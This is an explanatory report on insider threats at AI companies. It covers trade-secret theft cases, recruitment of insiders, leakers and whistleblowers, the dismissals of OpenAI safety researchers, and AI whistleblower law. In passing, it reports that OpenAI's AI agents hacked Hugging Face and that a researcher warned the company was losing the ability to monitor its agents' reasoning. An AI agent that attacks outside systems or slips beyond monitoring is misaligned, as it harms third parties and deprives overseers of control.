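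Prosecutors replied that a jury could infer he had the plan from the start. They also argued that he continued the same crime in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. Chhabria answered that they had never put the second argument to the jury. On 20 August 2026, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but upheld the seven theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

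On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge also ordered more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, although Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". In the August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he had used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Both descriptions are partly justified, since Ding copied files for nearly a year but there is little sign that he did much with them.

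Ding's appeal is under way (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned his business network of five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

### How Ding compares with CERT's cases

| Feature | CERT's 48 cases | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure and position | 75% were current employees | Current employee, three years after joining |
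| Job change pending | 65% had a new job or a competing company | In talks with Rongshu when the copying began |
| Outside offer | Outsiders actively recruited 25% | Chief technology officer, about three weeks after the first upload |
| Foreign link | 25% gave information to a foreign company or government | Worked for one Chinese start-up and founded another |
| Earlier warning sign | 23% showed dissatisfaction; 31% deceived the employer | An alert about 66 uploaded files, which Google closed |
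| How found | 72% by non-technical employees, where known | A tip about a public presentation |

Ding shares features with both patterns. Like an entitled independent, he acted alone, mostly took material connected with his own work, and had a new job in mind. The length of the theft, the deception and the involvement of Chinese companies fit the ambitious leader better. CERT's rule of placing foreign cases in the second group would make him an ambitious leader, but that classification would not help Google understand how he worked.

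The advice to check what people downloaded in their last month would not have helped Google catch the charged uploads, which ended about eight months before he resigned. He did download the files again less than two weeks before resigning, but from his personal account to his personal computer, where an employer has little chance of seeing it. The pending job would have been a better clue if Google had known about it, but he had no formal offer at the time of the first upload.

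In an August 2022 exchange presented at the trial, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether Google's internal document library was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were, but that a person's knowledge was not once he had left the job. His lawyers said much the same about his notes. Ding's answer suggests he understood that copying the documents was a different matter from using what he knew. The exchange supports a milder version of CERT's idea about the sense of ownership, in which an engineer feels entitled to his expertise and is careless, or dishonest, about the difference between his expertise and the company's files.

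The public record contains no quarrel, reprimand or refused promotion involving Ding, so a manager looking for the warning signs described in the sabotage research would have found none. The Wire China's reporter thought that Ding did not seem fulfilled at Google, but it is easy to write that about someone who spent years looking for another job.

### How far the studies of American spies apply to engineers

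PERSEREC's espionage database covers only American citizens, so it would exclude Ding, a Chinese national with permanent residence, even if all his convictions had stood. This limits what AI companies can learn from it, since they hire researchers from many countries.

The spies PERSEREC studies are also extremely rare. Its database contains 209 people, or about three a year. In 1985, a record year, the authorities arrested 11 Americans for espionage, according to the preface to Herbig's 2017 report. These numbers depend heavily on how hard counterintelligence officers look for spies, so a rise or fall in arrests is weak evidence that the number of spies has changed.

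The database suggests that motives have changed. An earlier edition, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), drew attention to divided loyalties, meaning an attachment to another country that competes with loyalty to the United States. But 65% of American spies were still native-born, according to a summary in Secrecy News, so an employer who treated foreign birth as the main warning sign would have missed about two-thirds of them. Without a comparison group, the figure also can't show how much risk any one naturalised citizen poses.

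Similarly, three-quarters of CERT's theft cases involved no foreign beneficiary, so the typical buyer or new employer was another American company. The average financial impact of the foreign cases was over four times that of the domestic ones. Companies have good reason to worry about both, but a security programme built around foreign agents would not address most of the thefts in CERT's collection.

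The line between the two offences can also depend on what prosecutors choose to charge. Chenguang Gong, a dual US-Chinese citizen and former engineer at a Southern California company, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research site in the Los Angeles area. They included technology that the US government uses to detect nuclear missile launches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received 46 months in prison, almost four times Ding's term. A count of espionage convictions would leave him out, despite the military value of what he took.

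Some findings about government spies should still apply to engineers. In both settings, the person needs access to information and somewhere to take it, and a tie to another country can provide the destination. The main difference is that an engineer can lawfully resign and use most of what he knows at a competitor, including a foreign one, whereas an official has no legitimate way to sell defence secrets. At Ding's trial, the prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury that it was no crime to leave Google, start a business in China or want China to succeed. Talks with a recruiter, trips abroad and meetings with investors might justify questioning someone who handles military secrets, but they are also a normal part of changing jobs for AI engineers. In Ding's case, they were part of a crime only because he had copied files.

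## How outsiders recruit or place insiders

An outsider who wants a company's secrets can get help from three kinds of insider. A volunteer offers material without being asked. A recruit is an ordinary employee whom an outsider pays, persuades or pressures into helping after they are hired. A plant applies for the job intending to betray the employer, usually for someone else. Checks before hiring can catch a plant, but not a recruit who had no bad intentions at the time. Reports of suspicious approaches won't reveal a volunteer, because no outsider approached them.

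*Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of insider research, describes a 2005 scheme by Cole and Ring that separates self-motivated, recruited and planted insiders. The self-motivated group includes insiders who volunteer to help outsiders, but also people who act with no outsider involved, such as an administrator who deletes a database in revenge. CPNI (2021), in guidance for employers during the pandemic, used much the same three groups and added former employees.

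Planted insiders seem to be rare. According to *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine, deliberate infiltration accounted for 6% of the incidents in CPNI's 2013 study. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015) also concludes from that study that people often join with no malicious intent and change their loyalties later. The other 94% or so of incidents are harder to interpret because they include both insiders whom outsiders recruited and insiders who stole or leaked on their own.

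The low figure seems to conflict with Cole and Ring's view that malicious organisations prefer to plant their own people. They reasoned that recruitment is risky for both sides, since the employee may report the approach and the recruiter may walk into a trap. But a plant has to get hired and then take time to earn trust, while a recruit already has the job and the access. Both claims could still be true, because CPNI's cases cover every kind of insider act, including many with no outsider behind them. Plants could be a much larger share of the cases that an outsider organised. Employers may also be least likely to catch well-trained plants, so the figure may undercount them.

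The study's demographic findings do little to distinguish the routes. *Mastering Risk Management* reports that the vast majority of the insiders were men, and also mentions a desire for recognition as a motive alongside financial gain. As with the American spies, the figure for men means little without a comparison group.

A volunteer can become something like a recruit. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, hoping to avoid bankruptcy by selling some information once, for $50,000. Randy Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, retells what followed from the memoir of Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy. Cherkashin paid Ames, made no threats, and said that his only concern was Ames's safety. He told Ames that the KGB needed to know who might expose him in order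 to protect him. Ames wrote down the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union and went on spying for nine years. Cherkashin had good reason to exaggerate his powers of persuasion, but Ames did start out planning only one sale.

### Access comes before motive

Burkett describes a six-step cycle that CIA officers follow to recruit and handle agents. They spot people who could supply information that analysts or policymakers want, then assess whether those people have the position and access to get it, and begin to consider what might motivate them. Next they develop a relationship with the person, ask the person to spy, and meet and train the new agent. Finally, they hand the agent to another officer or end the relationship. The article is about American officers recruiting foreigners. Other countries' services and criminal gangs may be less methodical, but they too would gain little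 from recruiting an employee who lacks access to what they want.

An employer's list of likely targets should therefore start from jobs and permissions. At an AI company, it would include engineers who can access model weights, administrators, support staff, and assistants who know when and where the leadership meets, whether or not they have debts or grievances. Executives are also targets, although staff screening seldom covers them.

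CPNI argued that outsiders turn to insiders as organisations improve their physical and computer defences. Its paper on the misuse of IT systems has a separate category for cases in which an insider helps outside hackers into a network. Such an insider may have no technical skill and may not personally take anything.

### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

The usual explanation for why people agree to spy is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise, meaning blackmail) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the scheme to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. *All About MICE*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also applies it to private companies, where the recruiter may be a competitor. NPSA's list for employers is nearly the same: financial gain, revenge or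 notoriety, fear or coercion, and ideology.

Burkett says money is the first motive CIA officers think of. He cites Herbig's 2008 figures, in which 47% of American spies in the first 32 years of the data said they did it for money, rising to 74% of those exposed in the 1980s. A spy's spending sometimes reveals the money. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year but paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work. However, Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who spied for the CIA in the 1950s, probably received only a few thousand dollars in total and spent it carefully.

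Spies who act from ideology can be even harder to notice. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and took no salary for it. During that time the agency promoted her and gave her several awards. A manager looking for unexplained wealth, poor performance or open resentment would have had little reason to suspect her.

Burkett says that CIA training discourages blackmail. People who spy under threat tend to be angry and do just enough to avoid punishment, and they may turn on the person threatening them. Ego, another motive for spying, covers the wish to feel important, and Burkett includes the desire for revenge. His examples are a disgruntled diplomat, an officer passed over for promotion and an intelligence officer sidelined for drinking. These people resemble the disappointed employees in CERT's sabotage model, so the same grievance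 could lead one person to delete files and another to listen to a recruiter.

ASIS International notes that most recruits have more than one motive. That makes the scheme realistic but hard to use for prediction, since almost everyone at a technology company would like more money or recognition.

Burkett objects instead that MICE gives recruiters a one-sided view of agents as people with weaknesses to exploit. An officer who assumes that an agent only wants money may treat a committed person as hired help and lose them. Recruiters who use MICE can also overlook people who have no obvious weakness but might still agree. He proposes replacing MICE with six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion. Burkett wrote for recruiters, but his examples also suggest what an employee could notice when someone is trying to recruit them.

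| Principle | Why it influences people | What the target may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel obliged to return a favour | A new contact helps with a small problem, such as a visa, and later wants something back |
| Authority | People tend to go along with someone of high standing | The contact hints at powers beyond their stated job, such as hiring well-paid consultants |
| Scarcity | An opportunity looks more valuable when it may disappear | Pressure to decide before there is time to ask anyone |
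| Commitment and consistency | People want to act in line with what they have already said or done | A request for something trivial but not public, such as an internal phone list, followed by larger requests |
| Liking | People warm to those who resemble and praise them | A contact who shares every interest and wants to become a confidant |
| Social proof | People look to others to see what is acceptable | Assurances that others in the same position already help |

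Burkett's evidence for the new scheme is weaker than he suggests. Cialdini's experiments tested requests in which the subjects had little to lose, and someone who agrees to buy a chocolate bar from a Boy Scout may still refuse to commit a crime. In the article's most serious example, from the Korean War, Chinese interrogators got some American prisoners to admit that life at home was imperfect, then to write about it and defend what they had written. Eventually a few confessed on film to war crimes they hadn't committed. But those men were prisoners, and an engineer approached by a recruiter can stop answering messages. Burkett also doesn't compare officers who used the principles with officers who didn't, and he reinterprets old cases to fit the scheme. For example, he says Popov spied partly because his CIA handler reminded him of his older brother.

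The two schemes also describe different things, since MICE lists reasons a person might agree and Cialdini's principles are ways to persuade them. An expensive gift could count as money under the first and reciprocation under the second. Still, if Burkett is right that a skilled recruiter can win over contented and solvent people, a company that monitors only debts and grievances will miss some of them. It then depends more on employees to recognise and report an approach, preferably before they have done a small first favour that they would be embarrassed to admit.

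Security teams cannot count on staff to report every such approach. In 2020 psychologists at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, posed as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary and sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company near Washington. They based the three messages on real ones from foreign adversaries, and each went further than the last. Some employees reported the messages and others did not, according to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, and the psychologists invited people from both groups to a one-hour interview to learn why. Those who did not report the messages did not necessarily answer them, and some probably took them for ordinary recruiter spam.

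### The Alfozan case at OpenAI

In the most recent case at an AI lab, prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, of plugging a hidden audio recorder into the back of a television in an OpenAI executive conference room on 28 September 2026. No court has yet tested the accusation. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 on $385,000 a year with a $2.2 million equity grant. Most of what follows comes from the prosecutors' detention memorandum, which argues for keeping him in custody until trial, as reported in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

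The recorder allegedly stayed in the room for at least several days, and OpenAI's executives met government officials there around that time. Prosecutors say Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build such a device, and that he encrypted the recordings. Investigators also reported finding photographs of at least one other concealed recorder and of equipment in other meeting rooms. They found a similar device in his bag, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*. His notes suggested he meant to collect the devices before leaving the company.

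Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and urged him to join it, writing that "Saudi needs you more than [sic] the US!" Alfozan agreed but said he would not leave until his stock vested.

The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly one-way to Riyadh with his wife and baby son. His wife and son left the next day on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to prosecutors. A federal judge refused him bail as a flight risk, and found it notable that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the full amount. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

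None of this establishes that the Saudi state directed Alfozan. Cybernews, citing CNBC's reading of the filing, notes that prosecutors do not say whether the royal asked him to plant a recorder or steal anything. The messages they quote are about a job. If the allegations are true, the public evidence does not show whether he acted for a government, a future employer or himself. It also does not show whether outsiders placed him at OpenAI or recruited him there. If the messages ran through all of 2025, they began before OpenAI hired him, but nothing public suggests that he took the OpenAI job in order to spy.

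Most of the alleged signs would have been invisible to OpenAI in September.

| Fact or allegation | Who could have seen it before anyone found the recorder |
|---|---|
| No criminal record; US permanent resident since 2020 | OpenAI, and both facts would have reassured it |
| Two months of parental leave from October | OpenAI, as an ordinary staff request |
| Searches about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials | OpenAI, if it reviewed records of internal searches |
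| A recorder behind the television | Anyone who inspected the room |
| Messages with the Saudi royal | The two people exchanging them |
| Research on recording devices | Someone with access to his wife's chatbot account |
| Photographs and notes about the devices | Someone with access to his phone and belongings |
| One-way flight to Riyadh | His family and whoever handled the booking |

His Saudi nationality was also visible, but it was not a sign of anything he was doing. The searches were the only visible conduct that pointed towards the alleged plan, and even they could have been innocent, since a Saudi employee might be curious about his company's dealings with his country. A physical search of the room did not depend on suspecting anyone. Anthropic had announced in 2025 that it would start sweeping its offices for hidden devices, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping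 offices for hidden devices*.

CERT's advice to review what people took in their last month works only if the employer knows they are leaving. Alfozan was allegedly about to move to another continent, but OpenAI's staff records showed only that he would be on parental leave for two months.

The usual money motive fits him poorly because a man with his salary and equity was hardly desperate, although he apparently delayed his departure for the equity. The royal's appeal to national loyalty fits ideology in MICE, and the royal's very high status fits authority in Burkett's scheme. But a sincere official trying to bring talented people home could make the same appeal.

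### Bribes, open offers and false identities

An earlier Saudi case, at Twitter, was much closer to a classic recruitment and ended in a conviction. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships for a region that included the Middle East. He could see users' names, dates of birth and IP addresses, which help to locate a person, even though he was not an engineer. According to Novinky.cz's *Zaměstnanec Twitteru jako agent Saúdů*, Saudi contacts approached him several times in 2014, and after a meeting in London an intermediary gave him a watch worth $20,000. Soon afterwards he identified a dissident behind an anonymous account, and some months later another.

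An adviser to the Saudi crown prince paid $300,000 for this into an account belonging to Abouammo's father. Abouammo later lied to the FBI about the amount and forged records to make the money look like consulting fees. A California jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and of lying to the FBI. American prosecutors had also accused Ali Alzabarah, another former Twitter employee, and Ahmed Almutairi, who worked for the royal family, according to Zerkalo.az's *Бывших сотрудников Twitter обвинили в шпионаже в пользу Саудовской Аравии*.

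Twitter had a better chance of noticing Abouammo's conduct than OpenAI had of noticing what Alfozan is alleged to have done. Abouammo's money went to a relative's account, which Twitter could not see, but someone at work might have noticed the watch. His lookups were a more useful sign, because a partnerships manager rarely needs an anonymous critic's private details. CPNI's categories of IT misuse include "illegal lookups", in which an employee opens records without a legitimate reason. A company can check for them by comparing each lookup with the employee's duties.

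That check works less well for support workers, such as the ones criminals bribed at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2025. Support workers open customers' records all day, so a corrupt lookup can resemble an honest one. An employer would have to look instead for records opened when no customer had asked for help, or for workers who open unusually many records. The Saudi contacts were also after something more specific, the names behind particular accounts, and cultivated one man to get them. A gang that wants customer data in general can use almost any support worker with access, and can easily approach another if one refuses.

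Some criminal groups advertise for insiders instead of approaching them individually. ZeroFox's *The Malicious Insider Threat* (2026) warns that employees can increasingly easily find offers to "switch sides" on social media and the dark web. ZeroFox is a security company and benefits when customers worry about this, so its claim of an increase needs independent support. Advertising reverses the order that Burkett describes, because the gang waits for someone with access to come forward. An employee who responds is therefore partly a volunteer and partly a recruit. Colleagues have no developing friendship with a recruiter to notice, but the company's security staff can read the public advertisements.

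Some outsiders apply for jobs under a false identity, so they have already deceived the company before their first day of work. North Korean workers have obtained jobs at technology companies this way. In its October 2026 filing to offer shares to the public, Anthropic warned that someone could seek a job there under a false identity to reach its confidential information, and that outsiders could pressure existing employees to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies use such filings to list things that might go wrong, so these warnings are not evidence that anyone has tried this at Anthropic.

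Identity checks help against applicants who use false names, but they would not stop every plant. Cole and Ring describe organisations that find a suitable person, train them, get them hired and let them earn the employer's trust before asking anything of them. That person can apply under their own name, with real qualifications and a clean record, and may do good work for years.

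## Who leaks, and how leaking differs from whistleblowing

Most leakers are not paid, and they usually give the information to a journalist or post it online. Many leak cases therefore have no buyer, handler or new employer for investigators to find. Leakers' motives range from sharing gossip to protecting the public.

| Purpose | Invented example at an AI company | Could it count as whistleblowing? |
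|---|---|---|
| Product gossip | An engineer tells a blog when the next model will come out | No, because a release date reveals no danger or wrongdoing |
| Influence over company policy | A manager sends a reporter the plan for a military contract, hoping that public anger will stop it | Only if the plan is dangerous or unlawful |
| Grievance | A researcher who missed a promotion gives a newspaper his director's private messages | Possibly, if the messages reveal wrongdoing |
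| Disclosure of danger or wrongdoing | A tester sends a journalist proof that her employer hid a failed safety test | Possibly, though the law protects reports to a regulator more readily |

One leak can serve several purposes. When OpenAI's board briefly removed its CEO, Sam Altman, in November 2023, insiders leaked a claim that the board had acted out of fear of a powerful model called Q*. The leak could have been gossip, an attempt to sway the dispute or a sincere warning. Tools that trace leaks can identify the leaker but not the motive.

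### What research finds about leakers

*Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017) extends a theory of espionage to cover leaking. Wilder, a clinical psychologist at the CIA, argues that a troubled personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity lead a person to spy or leak, and that they make each other worse. A reckless or self-important person tends to run into more crises, such as a dismissal or a divorce, and a crisis weakens their judgement until leaking looks like a way out.

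According to Wilder, the traits that psychologists consistently find in spies are psychopathy (remorseless, thrill-seeking use of other people), narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity. She concedes that many people who never do anything wrong have some of these traits. In her view, spies lack the empathy, foresight or respect for rules that keeps these traits in check in other people.

Wilder thinks opportunity has changed the most. Many news outlets now have online drop boxes where anyone can leave documents anonymously. The usual reward is attention, which leakers can enjoy anonymously as they watch admirers and opponents argue over what they released. A spy's handler tries to keep the spy calm and hidden, but a leaker has no handler, so Wilder expects leakers to disclose more and more until someone identifies them. A tester who reports one failed safety test and then stops would not fit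 this pattern.

The evidence for applying the theory to leakers is thin. Wilder first published it in 2003, in a classified article that covered only spies and drew on Project Slammer, in which American intelligence agencies interviewed more than 40 imprisoned spies. She describes the 2017 essay as "more provisional" than the original. She also treats whistleblowers, who use legal channels, as a separate group and limits the essay to self-serving spies, so it cannot show how common selfless motives are among leakers.

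The known cases also leave out many leakers. Wilder cites a 2013 *Harvard Law Review* article suggesting that senior officials tolerate weak enforcement against leaks because they benefit from it. A published reply attributed the weak enforcement to legal, technical and political obstacles instead. Either way, most government leakers never face prosecution, and researchers mostly study the few who do. Known cases at companies may also leave out leakers, since an executive who briefs a reporter to win an internal argument is unlikely to order an investigation into the leak.

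The famous leak cases have little in common. APU Edge, a site linked to American Military University, compares five government leakers, including Daniel Ellsberg, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. They took different kinds of information, and each used a different tool: a photocopier, a printer, a mobile phone, a CD and a memory card. Even if the five were more alike, they would be too few to build a profile from.

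The larger collections of cases mix leakers with spies. Jaros and colleagues studied defence department cases involving 83 people. Of these, 79 were men, but their ages ranged from 15 to 66, and the team concluded that there was "no demographic profile". Money was the most common motive, followed by ideology. If Wilder is right that leakers are rarely paid, those who acted for money were probably mostly spies.

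*Understanding disclosure motivations and their linguistic correlates*, from the British security research centre CREST, describes an analysis of written accounts by 848 ordinary people about why they disclose sensitive information about someone they know. The participants mostly gave reasons such as moral duty, rather than revenge or money. People tend to describe their own motives kindly, and sharing information about an acquaintance is different from leaking an employer's files. But the sharp contrast with Wilder suggests that the motives researchers find depend heavily on whom they ask. Neither source is based on staff at technology companies.

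### What research finds about whistleblowers

Researchers often define whistleblowing more broadly than the law does. According to *The Sound of Silence*, the most common definition is Near and Miceli's from 1985, under which a whistleblower is any current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act on them. Wilder instead distinguishes whistleblowers from leakers by the channel they use. An employee who gives a newspaper proof of an immoral but lawful practice could therefore be a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition and a leaker under Wilder's, and have no legal protection.

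Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing, including its seriousness, were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they actually did. This limits their use in predicting who will speak up.

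*Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes the view that older, longer-serving and more senior employees are more likely to have the commitment and power to speak up instead of leaving. This profile is almost the opposite of the unstable leaker Wilder describes. In the pooled studies, people also said they were more willing to report a wrongdoer they were close to, which is surprising because loyalty might be expected to keep them quiet.

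Much of this research asks people, often students, what they would do in an imagined situation. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that researchers have worried for decades that such answers do not predict real behaviour, but have rarely tested whether they do. An employee who reports real wrongdoing may be risking a career, a risk that survey respondents do not face.

A person's role also affects which problems they see, since people who test models for dangers will find more dangers than people who sell the models. If managers dismiss a warning, the tester may repeat it, keep copies of the evidence and ask outside experts whether she is right. An employee preparing to leak out of spite might do the same things.

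Critics can also use a whistleblower's personality to discredit them. Wilder mentions the former tobacco executive portrayed in the film *The Insider*, who worked with a reporter to disclose that his company had suppressed evidence that it knew about and manipulated the addictive ingredients of cigarettes. The film and the magazine article it was based on also covered doubts about his mental stability, motives and honesty. Such doubts may be relevant to whether a witness is reliable, but they did not change the facts about the cigarettes.

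### The dismissals of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 1 October, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the first report, by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reported that the accusations included passing material to an outside AI safety organisation.

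That July, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate from its offices for six days. METR published its report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni says he worked on it too.

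The three gave their side in posts and a public letter on 8 October. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believes he was actually fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

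Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The letter, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

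Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. She said she had needed the access for work and could not get IT to remove it afterwards. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", and Wang said the reasons given were "simply not adding up".

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it forgave good-faith mistakes. It also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each of the three had broken the rules more than once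 and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not publish its evidence, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because that employee was a critic. To find out, an investigator would need to compare how OpenAI treated critics and non-critics who mishandled similar information, but no such comparison is public.

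The disputed facts also show that common warning signs do little to distinguish a leaker from a conscientious employee. Frequent contact with METR could point to a leak, but it was also part of Korbak's job. An employee might remove details from a document before sharing it to conceal something or out of caution. Access to an executive's inbox could mean that the employee was snooping or, as Wang says, that the IT department had not acted on a request.

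Open dissent is an even weaker sign. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. A security team that treated a signature as suspicious would have flagged all of them. Investigators would do better to ask what a person disclosed, to whom, and whether anyone had approved it.

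### Earlier dismissals and the exit agreements

Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relied on a report in The Information. Aschenbrenner was a member, and Izmailov a former member, of the "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The report did not make clear what they had allegedly leaked.

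Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that OpenAI had advertised a few months earlier for an "insider risk investigator" to analyse unusual activity. It adds that the news of the dismissals was itself leaked.

A separate dispute that year concerned what people could say after leaving OpenAI. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

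A non-disparagement agreement restricts more than a confidentiality agreement, which protects particular information, such as a model's design. A non-disparagement agreement may prevent someone from criticising a company even when the criticism reveals no secrets, so it is hard to defend as a protection against leaks.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

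### Which disclosures the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The act limits that term to risks such as an AI model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof.

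The protection is also limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a software engineer who happens to discover the same danger may not be protected. It applies when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not when they report to journalists or outside research groups. Talking to METR would therefore not qualify under SB 53, although Korbak's warnings to his managers might, if they concerned a catastrophic risk.

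The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. People can report inside the company or to a public authority. The directive protects public disclosures in fewer situations, such as when earlier reports brought no proper response in time, or when the person reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger.

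Under the directive's preamble, the motives of the person reporting are also irrelevant. An employee who reports a real breach out of anger at a manager can have the same protection as one who acts from conscience. A company that investigates only whether the person was disgruntled would not learn whether the report is protected.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation or a security vulnerability. Violations would include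 a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, even if the danger broke no law. Security vulnerabilities would include lapses that could let a foreign entity steal AI technology. The bill offers no financial rewards.

The bill's sponsors have little time left, because it will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. Grassley is a Republican, but the bill has support from both parties, so someone could reintroduce it.

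Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July 2026 and would bring state safety laws for advanced AI under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Whether the protections for employees in California's SB 53 survived would depend on the final wording.

### Whether hunting for leakers silences safety concerns

Critics argue that leak investigations can silence people who have leaked nothing. Employees often see an AI system's dangers before outsiders do, and they may need to discuss confidential details to find out how serious a danger is. If a company dismisses people who did this without explaining which rule they broke, the safest choice for their colleagues is to say less. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being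 told why".

This effect can occur even if Wang is wrong about her own dismissal, because colleagues respond to what they believe happened. Even a justified dismissal can frighten them if the company keeps its reasons private. Sayidali and colleagues make a similar point about a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is almost impossible to prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will notice this.

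OpenAI replied that its staff argue about safety every day and that it encourages them to. It said it agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' letter and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It also argued that its work requires "a high degree of trust". That argument has some force, because a company that cannot trust its researchers with secrets will share fewer of them, leaving fewer people able to notice a danger. It may also be less willing to let in groups such as METR if it expects employees to give those groups unapproved material.

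But this reply is more convincing when the rules are clear than when they are vague. An employer can write down which outside groups researchers may talk to and what they may share with them, and it can tell a dismissed employee in writing which rule they broke, without publishing anyone's personnel file. If it does neither, a careful employee can't tell which conversations are allowed and which could get them fired.

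Direct evidence of a chilling effect at AI companies is scarce. The three researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and OpenAI says debate continues. Neither side has published counts of safety reports from before and after the dismissals.

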